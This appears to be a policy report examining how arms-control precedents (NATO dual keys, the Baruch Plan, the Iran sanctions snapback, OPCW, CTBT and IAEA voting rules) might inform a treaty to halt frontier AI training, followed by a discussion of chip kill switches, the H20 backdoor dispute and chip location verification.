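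The closest AI equivalent would be a jointly owned data centre that ran only with two governments' consent, while each country's other data centres ran freely. This might suit a shared research project, but either government's refusal would stop only that project. To halt frontier training, the United States and China would each need a key to data centres owned by the other and located on its territory, and dual-key weapons are not a precedent for that arrangement.

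Britain and the United States were also allies preparing to fight the same enemy. Both wanted the missiles to work in a war, and neither would have gained by disabling them in peacetime. Rivals in AI, however, might gain a lot by refusing a licence at the right moment. The United States tried to share control of atomic energy with its main rival, the Soviet Union, through the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the plan failed.

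Withholding consent is also much less disruptive with nuclear weapons than with AI chips. A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in a vault, and neither government ever had to decide whether to turn its Thor key in a war. AI chips are useful only while they run. If their licences lasted two weeks, each government would have to renew its consent 26 times a year, and a refusal would soon leave expensive machines idle and could disrupt civilian work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI lacks the fairly sharp division between peaceful and military uses that nuclear technology has.

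Companies would therefore press for longer licences or automatic renewal, and governments would often have good reasons to agree. Military planners gave up keeping Thor warheads separate from their missiles because reuniting them would have taken at least 24 hours, and the planners wanted to be able to fire within 15 minutes. Each step towards a more convenient chip licence could similarly leave the veto formally in place but harder to use in time.

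The coded lock is a better technical precedent than the two keys. Like the chips that Petrie proposes, a locked weapon needs an authorisation that someone elsewhere can withhold, even when another country holds the weapon. Wiesner's hardest problem, a foreign power that seizes the device and has time to work on the lock, also applies to chips. But a thief needs to unlock only one bomb to cause a disaster, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working for weeks or months. A chip lock that an expert could eventually break might therefore still prevent frontier training if each chip took long enough to unlock.

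The United States held the codes to the locks on NATO's nuclear weapons, but a host country could still refuse to fly the mission. Locks on the world's AI chips would also require a decision about who holds the codes. If one government held them all, other countries could refuse to train models on their own territory, as they already can, but they could not stop that government from training its own.

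## Vetoes in nuclear diplomacy: the Baruch Plan and the Iran sanctions snapback

NATO's dual keys gave each ally a veto over firing a weapon. In two other nuclear negotiations, governments tried to stop great powers from using their UN Security Council vetoes to shield a country that broke the rules. The Council can order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members can block an order by voting against it. Those members are the United States, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), China, Britain and France.

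In 1946 the United States proposed removing the UN Security Council veto for atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. In 2015 the Council agreed on a procedure that would bring back sanctions on Iran unless members voted to keep them lifted. Three European governments used it in 2025.

### An authority that would own the uranium

The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to control the new technology. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department prepared the American position with the help of outside consultants, including David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

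*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the consultants finished in March 1946, argues that inspection alone would fail and gives uranium mining as an example. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors must establish what every mine's output is for. Giving an international body the sole right to mine makes any other mine a violation, so inspectors only have to find it. MIRI's draft takes the same approach to AI chips, since an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a breach whatever it is computing.

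The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants among many countries. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), no country would gain a decisive lead if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

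The report proposed no punishments for violations. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, says the consultants expected a serious violation to lead to war. Acheson saw the plan as a way to warn the other countries, while they still had time to respond, that someone had started to build a bomb.

### Baruch's demand and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with good connections in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible, and said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that there would be little time for debate, since a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it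 had prepared in secret.

This demand was awkward for the United States. During the UN Charter negotiations, American officials had looked for ways to let the Council override a permanent member. Wu explains that they gave up because the administration would not let anyone send American forces into action without American consent. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed adding sanctions to the atomic plan because they considered sanctions unworkable in the political circumstances. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also had doubts, but Truman sided with Baruch.

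Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. The two sides' positions, including details they added during the talks, differed on almost everything:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium supplies | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposal once controls were working, with no date | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
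| Dangerous plants | International management | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Free access, including searches for secret sites | Periodic visits to declared sites |
| Punishment | Security Council, without a veto | National law, with the Council's veto intact |

### Who would go first

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both immediately. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then withdraw before giving up much.

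The Soviet order, which abolished the bombs first and left controls to a second treaty, was no fairer than the American one. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in place. Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser, argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. A ban might also never lead to inspections, since even the Soviet negotiators recognised that nobody could guarantee the second treaty.

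A timetable might have narrowed this gap, but the United States never offered one. It promised to dispose of its bombs once the safeguards made everyone secure, and most of the Commission's members wanted the Commission to decide when each stage was complete. Ten of the twelve members supported the American plan, so the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted. The Soviet Union later offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, but still rejected the majority's proposals.

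China would have a similar reason to worry about an AI council made up mostly of American allies. But the order of steps might favour China, since an agreement based on locked chips would probably bind the United States first.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

By the end of the year the two sides had moved closer on one point. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers which show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov warned Stalin in November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting international control. Stalin agreed to add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal. Kihss (1946) reported for the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko then accepted that inspectors could take appropriate decisions by majority vote. The two sides still disagreed over the veto on punishment, but no longer over a veto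 on the inspectors' daily work.

Baruch pressed for a vote anyway. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing his main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946), Gromyko's main objections were that the control system would not be placed specifically within the Security Council, that the veto rule amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

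No country had a veto in the Commission, so the two abstentions did not stop the report. The report supported Baruch's position against the veto, but it was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the Commission admitted it was deadlocked. The talks stopped in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

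### Why the plan failed

Kihss described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement in December 1946, and Wu also treats it as a serious obstacle. The veto probably made less practical difference than either side suggested. The only punishment likely to stop a great power from building a bomb was war, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in that case. According to the Commission's report, a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence, for which they would not need the Council's permission. The Soviet Union still had a good reason to keep its veto, because without it a Council majority friendly to Washington could legally authorise an attack.

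The Soviet Union's determination to build its own bomb is a stronger explanation. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Although he was recalling events long past, his claim fits the dates. According to the Wilson Center's account, Stalin's concession on inspection should not be read as a wish for agreement, because he wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly and needed a coherent alternative to the American plan.

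American policy made the Soviet bomb harder to prevent. Gromyko said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so each government's refusal gave the other a reason to refuse. Many American officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan, and that both governments kept negotiating for propaganda.

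Inspection was a separate obstacle. The United States needed enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, but inspectors with that much access could also have identified targets for American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied one government without seeming to threaten the other's survival.

They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right, though the veto is the weakest of the four causes. The United States would have given up little by dropping its demand on the veto, and the two sides would still have disagreed about inspection, ownership and who should disarm first.

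Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong in nuclear and conventional forces, because each could then have matched the other's concessions. AI may offer better prospects in this respect, since Chinese models are months behind American ones, whereas in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. But private companies develop most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder for other countries to monitor than nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although some have revived the idea of an international authority.

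### How the snapback reversed the default

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). It created a problem for the Western governments, because restoring the UN sanctions if Iran later cheated would normally require a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

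The Security Council solved this in Resolution 2231, which it passed unanimously in July 2015. The resolution lifted the old sanctions but included a way to bring them back, known as the snapback:

1. Any country taking part in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Within 30 days, the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one in the first ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
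3. If the resolution passed, the sanctions stayed lifted. If it failed, they returned at the end of the 30 days.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted, even if the other fourteen members supported it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* points out that the same country could propose the resolution and then veto it. Permanent members that wanted to protect Iran could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

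Russia and China voted for the Iran snapback, perhaps because it applied only to Iran. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its veto over its own punishment. No permanent member has yet accepted a snapback that applies to its own conduct.

The procedure also left room for dispute over who could start it. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, but in 2020 his administration tried to use the snapback. In a paper circulated by the United Nations (2020), the administration's lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Most of the Council disagreed, and other governments went on treating the sanctions as lifted.

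### The votes of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria in favour, nine members against and two abstaining. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal by the same margin. The proposal would have delayed the sanctions until 18 April 2026 to allow time for diplomacy, with a further extension possible, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

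Each resolution received only four votes in favour, so both would have failed even without a veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because if the same nine members had instead voted for a new resolution imposing sanctions, they would have had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Before the vote, opponents of the snapback had argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that a complaint must first go through the deal's own dispute procedure. Britain, France and Germany replied that they had activated that procedure in January 2020. Resolution 2231 named no court or other body to settle the disagreement, so each side could keep its own reading of the rules.

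Russia still calls the snapback illegal. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), it also says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. On this view, the sanctions ended for good and Russia has no duty to apply them. The United States and its European allies think the sanctions are in force and bind every UN member.

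### Sanctions without monitors

The snapback also restored a committee to oversee the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to report on violations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for the panel, but a year later they still had not been approved, according to the Associated Press (2026).

In September 2026 the governing board of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. The next day, Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. A week later the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it.

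The two countries could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could veto the renewal of the expert panel that would monitor compliance. The panel's mandate was about to expire and, as is usual, would lapse unless renewed, so inaction ended it. Russia had used the same method in March 2024 to end UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, accused Russia and China of trying to hide their own prohibited dealings with Iran. Her government was at war with Iran at the time, and without the panel no independent UN body can check the accusation. A monitoring team run by the United States, Britain, France and Germany could replace the panel and collect much of the same evidence, but Russia and China would have an easy excuse to dismiss its findings.

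The sanctions have not reopened Iran's nuclear sites to inspectors either. Since Israel and the United States bombed some of the sites in June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

### Using a reversed default for an AI halt

The snapback still gave the governments that accepted it a legal basis for action. They did not need Russia's help to freeze Iranian assets or refuse to sell arms to Iran. A halt to AI training would be harder to enforce without a dissenting government's help, because that government might control the data centre.

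Suppose a treaty bans a training run 30 days after any member complains about it, unless a council votes to let it continue. The United States complains about a run in Shanghai, and the vote to allow it fails. The run is now illegal, and China cannot veto the ban. But enforcement still depends on Chinese officials shutting down the data centre. If they say the complaint was invalid, as Russia did about the Iran snapback in 2025, the training continues and the other members are left with sanctions, sabotage or war.

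A reversed default would work better for measures that the other countries control. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, exporters could stop selling chips to a country after a complaint unless the members voted to continue sales. The accused country could not veto the cutoff, and operating licences could extend the pressure to any locked chips it already had.

A 30-day wait would be too long for AI training, as it would be for a chip licence. Training would have to stop as soon as a member complained, and the council could use the 30 days to decide whether to let it resume. But then any member could halt a rival laboratory's training for a month just by complaining, and could complain again when the month ended. Requiring a joint complaint from two governments, or a finding from independent experts, would make such harassment harder.

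The treaty would also need to protect its inspectors. Their mandate and funding could continue until members voted to end them, and a neutral official could fill vacant posts if governments failed to agree on appointments. Otherwise, a government unable to block the halt could wait for the inspectors' mandate to expire.

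## How existing arms control bodies vote on inspections and breaches

The Iran snapback restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has used a similar default for inspections. Any member can have inspectors sent to a site in another member's territory unless a large majority votes to stop them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires 30 governments to vote for a visit before inspectors can set out. The IAEA's board votes on whether a country has broken its nuclear obligations. These votes can lead to an inspection report or a formal finding, but none of the three bodies can shut down a weapons programme.

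### Chemical weapons: three quarters to stop an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, routinely inspects plants that governments declare. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, describes challenge inspections as a complement to these visits because they can also target undeclared sites. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, a member may not refuse a challenge inspection, whatever the site.

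The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out a very fast procedure:

1. The accusing member sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time.
2. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information and starts preparing a team.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.
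4. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

Neither the accusing state nor the suspected state may vote on whether to stop an inspection. Stopping one takes a larger majority than most of the council's decisions on matters of substance, which need only two thirds, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

The negotiators wanted speed because a factory that makes legitimate chemicals can also make weapons, and a week of debate would give a guilty government time to clean its equipment. In 1984, the United States had proposed inspections that states could not refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret American sites. Under the final text, a state must let inspectors in but may protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical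 weapons. It may also propose other ways to prove its innocence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with most abuse of inspection requests after the inspection. Once the inspectors have reported, the Executive Council reviews whether the accusing country misused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the cost. Regional groups choose the council's members, and each group reserves some of its seats for countries with large chemical industries. This gives the countries that receive the most inspections a say in how the system runs.

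### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, despite many suspected violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls such a request "uncharted territory". In April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a cylinder of toxic gas on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. The UN and the OPCW, which implements the convention, investigated chemical attacks in Syria through special arrangements outside the challenge procedure.

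A request needs no votes in favour, so the voting rule cannot be the obstacle. The main deterrent is probably the risk to the accuser. It must explain the basis for its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a secret method of surveillance. If the suspected state has already moved the evidence, or withholds it by claiming military secrecy, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accuser will have helped a guilty government clear its name.

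Retaliation is also easy, because the suspected state can request an inspection in return and needs no votes either. Governments can raise a concern in less dangerous ways, such as asking the other state for an explanation, which it must provide within ten days. After nearly thirty years without a challenge inspection, the first request would look like an exceptionally serious accusation.

The power to demand an inspection may deter cheating even if it goes unused, but nobody can tell how much. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could come at short notice, though by now it might reasonably conclude that nobody will request an inspection.

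The same reluctance could easily affect an AI treaty. If the United States demanded to inspect a Chinese data centre, China could demand to inspect an American one, where its inspectors might learn about unreleased models. With routine visits to all large data centres, no government would need to accuse another. For undeclared sites, a treaty could let its own inspectors start the process, so that no government had to request the inspection.

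### Nuclear tests: thirty votes to start an inspection

The test ban treaty relies first on a worldwide network of stations that detect earth tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. An on-site inspection is meant to settle whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. Under the full text in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), any member may request an inspection, and the suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If at least 30 of its 51 members vote in favour, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. As with chemical weapons, neither state concerned has a vote.

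This rule was a compromise between the major powers. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the five recognised nuclear powers made deals in 1996 on the treaty's scope and verification. Western governments had wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council stopped them, while China wanted a large majority to approve each one. A late draft required 26 votes, a simple majority, and the negotiators raised this to 30 to win China's support.

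Governments decide whether an inspection begins, but once it is under way, the inspectors' judgment normally stands unless enough council members vote against it. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless at least 26 members vote to end it. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the council, or 34 members, disagree.

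An AI treaty could treat a pause in training the same way, requiring broad support to start it and a majority to end it early. Then a few governments could not end the pause as soon as it became expensive.

The test ban treaty has stronger protection against frivolous inspection requests than the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request must rest on data from the monitoring network or on technical information that a state has collected lawfully with its own equipment, such as satellites. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the council. The evidence rule would work poorly for AI, because the best evidence of a hidden data centre may be the word of an engineer who works there.

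Six regions share the council's seats, from seven each for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and South Asia to ten each for Africa and for North America and Western Europe. Each region fills at least a third of its seats with countries chosen for their nuclear capabilities and their contribution to monitoring. One further seat per region goes to the country that has waited longest. A request supported by all 17 members from Europe and North America would still need 13 votes from other regions.

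Nobody has used the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's inspection procedure because the treaty is not in force. All 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear facilities must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect, even though the negotiators refused to give any country a veto over inspections.

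### The same request under both rules

Suppose 20 members of a 51-member council support a request to inspect a suspected site and 31 oppose it. Neither the accusing state nor the suspected state has a seat on the council.

Under the chemical weapons rule, blocking the inspection takes 39 votes, because three quarters of 51 is 38.25. The opponents have only 31, so the inspection goes ahead. Under the test ban rule, the inspection is not approved, because its supporters are ten votes short of the 30 they need.

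| Rule, applied to 51 members | Votes needed | Result with 20 for and 31 against | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 39 against, to stop the inspection | Goes ahead | Helps the accuser |
| Test ban treaty | 30 for, to approve the inspection | Rejected | Helps the suspected state |

Abstentions matter because many governments would prefer not to offend either side. If 20 members support an inspection request, 10 oppose it and 21 abstain, the request fails under the test ban rule despite having twice as much support as opposition. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection could go ahead with no supporters on the council if 13 members did not vote against it.

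A powerful state can therefore block an inspection under the test ban rule by persuading 22 members to do nothing. Under the chemical weapons rule, it would have to persuade 39 members to declare publicly that the request was frivolous, abusive or out of scope. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections easier to obtain, so it also produces more needless ones, which is tolerable if a visit costs little and reveals few secrets. A treaty might reasonably require more votes to halt training, which could cost a company far more.

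### The IAEA: a simple majority to find a breach

The IAEA's inspectors report suspected violations to its Director General, who passes them to the 35-member Board of Governors. Under the IAEA's Statute, the board decides most questions by a majority of members present and voting, so abstentions count for neither side. If the board finds a breach, it must call on the country to correct it and must report the breach to the UN Security Council.

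The Statute has no rule against frivolous accusations, but the process normally begins with the agency's own inspectors, and a finding still needs a majority. The Statute also does not bar an accused country that sits on the board from voting on its own case. The board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of nuclear material supplied through the agency. The full membership can suspend a persistent offender's privileges.

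The great powers probably accepted a simple majority without vetoes because the agency's penalties were weak. The Security Council, where they kept their vetoes, would decide on anything stronger. This avoided the argument over punishment that had divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

The founders argued instead about who would sit on the board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute to an American draft that reserved ten of 16 seats for the main suppliers of nuclear technology and materials. India warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it, and Egypt wanted countries claiming to be the most advanced to prove it. Belgium, then a leading producer of uranium, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers. Twelve countries eventually agreed on a 23-member board that mixed reserved and elected seats.

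Today the outgoing board chooses the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the board adds that region's most advanced country. The full membership elects another 22. Amendments to this formula take effect slowly. One adopted in 1984 to give China a reserved seat took six years to come into force, and another adopted in 1999 is still not in force.

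An AI council might similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. The United States and China would clearly qualify, but other countries would argue over the remaining seats. The ranking of countries could also change much faster than the treaty.

### The finding against Iran

On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to declare that Iran was not complying with its nuclear obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

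Iran responded the same day by announcing a new uranium enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The vote did not prevent the attack, and it may not have caused it, since rumours of an imminent Israeli strike were already circulating. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed the sites.

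The board kept voting, with slightly more support each time from June 2026:

| Date | What the board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran is in breach | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and account for its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its enriched uranium and let inspectors check it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | The agency must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

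If the IAEA board had needed the same share of its members as the test ban treaty requires, each resolution would have needed 21 of the 35 members in favour. Both 2025 resolutions would have failed, and the one described in Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) would have passed with exactly 21 votes.

Further votes did not give inspectors more access. After the November resolution, Iran cancelled an agreement on restarting inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A year later, it still rejected unlimited inspections. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said holding Iran responsible for the disruption confused cause and effect.

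The IAEA Statute requires the agency's board to report a breach to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting Iran required a separate resolution, which came almost 15 months after the board found a breach. A frontier training run could start and finish in that time. An AI treaty would need a fixed deadline, or a rule that a finding takes effect without another vote.

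The report is also unlikely to lead to action, because Russia and China can veto any action in the Security Council. The board had reported Iran once before, in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not obey. The great powers agreed on these measures, but their votes could not stop the programme.

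### Inspections on a council of two

MIRI's draft lets a suspected state vote on whether inspectors may visit its territory. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties bar both the accuser and the accused from voting, but copying that rule would not fix the problem at first, because the draft's council starts with only two members. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese data centre, nobody would be left to vote. The inspection could never happen under the test ban rule, which requires votes to approve an inspection, but would always happen under the chemical weapons rule, which requires votes to block one.

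The chemical weapons rule would therefore give each power an unconditional right to inspect the other. The United States and Russia accepted a similar right, limited to declared sites, in New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. An annual quota in an AI agreement would also discourage harassment, because a government that used up its inspections on nuisance visits would have none left when it had a real suspicion.

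## Fear of technology that a foreign government can switch off

A government that buys chips another government can switch off gives up some control of its machines in advance, whereas arms inspections leave a site's owner in control of them. China has accused Nvidia of selling it such chips, and Europeans have asked whether Washington could ground their American fighter jets. In June 2026 an order from Washington led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. These cases are imperfect precedents for a jointly held switch, because in each a single government held the power or was suspected of holding it. They are still useful evidence of how buyers behave when they think a foreign government can disable their technology.

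### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The US government restricted sales of the chip in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume, about two weeks before the summons.

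The regulator said it summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and because American AI experts had disclosed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, does not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

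This is weak evidence. A company may know how to build a remote shutdown without having put one into a particular product. The lawmakers' demand is, if anything, evidence against a hidden shutdown, because Congress would have less reason to require tracking in chips that already had it. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported, and nobody has published evidence to the contrary. But a Chinese customer can't easily check this, because a hidden function could lie dormant among billions of transistors for years, and the customer suspects the very company best placed to rule it out.

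China's purchasing decisions since then suggest security was only part of its concern. In August 2025 the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and in September they told the largest technology firms to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for China. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The following month China let three of its largest technology companies buy it. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, describes this as an attempt to balance China's need for AI against its wish to develop its own industry.

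Nvidia had not publicly given China any new way to inspect its chips in the meantime. The main change was that a better chip had become available. The Chinese government may sincerely fear a hidden switch and still accept the risk when the computing power is valuable enough. The accusation may also help it steer orders to Huawei.

The trade has since shrunk again. The US government still considers H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chips there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter and has told investors not to count on any revenue from the country.

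### Nvidia's case against any kill switch

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) denies the accusation and argues that nobody should build such controls, even for good purposes. Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. The paper argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that owners could not remove, that hackers would try to use it, and that it would damage trust in American technology. It compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

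Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled telephone calls but let the government recover the key to each conversation. Few people bought it. Nvidia cites the flaws that researchers found in the chip as proof that a deliberate weakness endangers everyone.

The Clipper chip is a more interesting precedent for shared control than Nvidia suggests. The government divided each chip's recovery key between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone. Both agencies were American and answered to the same president, so the split did little to reassure foreign customers. The chip's best-known flaw let users keep its strong encryption while shutting the government out. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data the government needed to find the right key, because only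 a 16-bit checksum protected it. With just 65,536 possible checksums, a computer could try random forgeries until one passed. A badly designed chip lock could fail the same way, and a country that relied on it would learn of the failure late.

Nvidia's security argument applies fully to a secret backdoor and to a command that turns off chips on receipt, since a thief who stole the key could send the command. It is weaker against operating licences, because stolen keys would let a thief keep a chip running but not stop it. To stop the chips under the four-of-five rule, an attacker would have to disable two governments' signing systems for longer than a licence lasts. That would be difficult but possible for a hostile state, and it would affect every data centre that used the system.

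The list of scanners and radar systems is less relevant to a halt on frontier training, because a treaty could limit the lock to chips sold for large data centres. But hospitals and banks increasingly rent computing from such data centres, so this limit would not protect them completely.

The argument also has a commercial motive. A company that sells to rival governments does best if none of them thinks another controls the product. Nvidia lobbied against earlier export restrictions, and Faisal reports that at a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting one of Banks's bills. This motive doesn't make the argument wrong, because customers might leave.

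### What the Chip Security Act would require

The tracking proposal that alarmed the Chinese regulator was the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan American bill introduced in May 2025 mainly to catch smugglers. A bill can require a location check, which shows the US government where a chip is, without requiring a function that shuts the chip down.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method is therefore better at showing that a chip is still near Frankfurt than at finding one that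 has stopped replying, and the chip keeps computing whatever the result.

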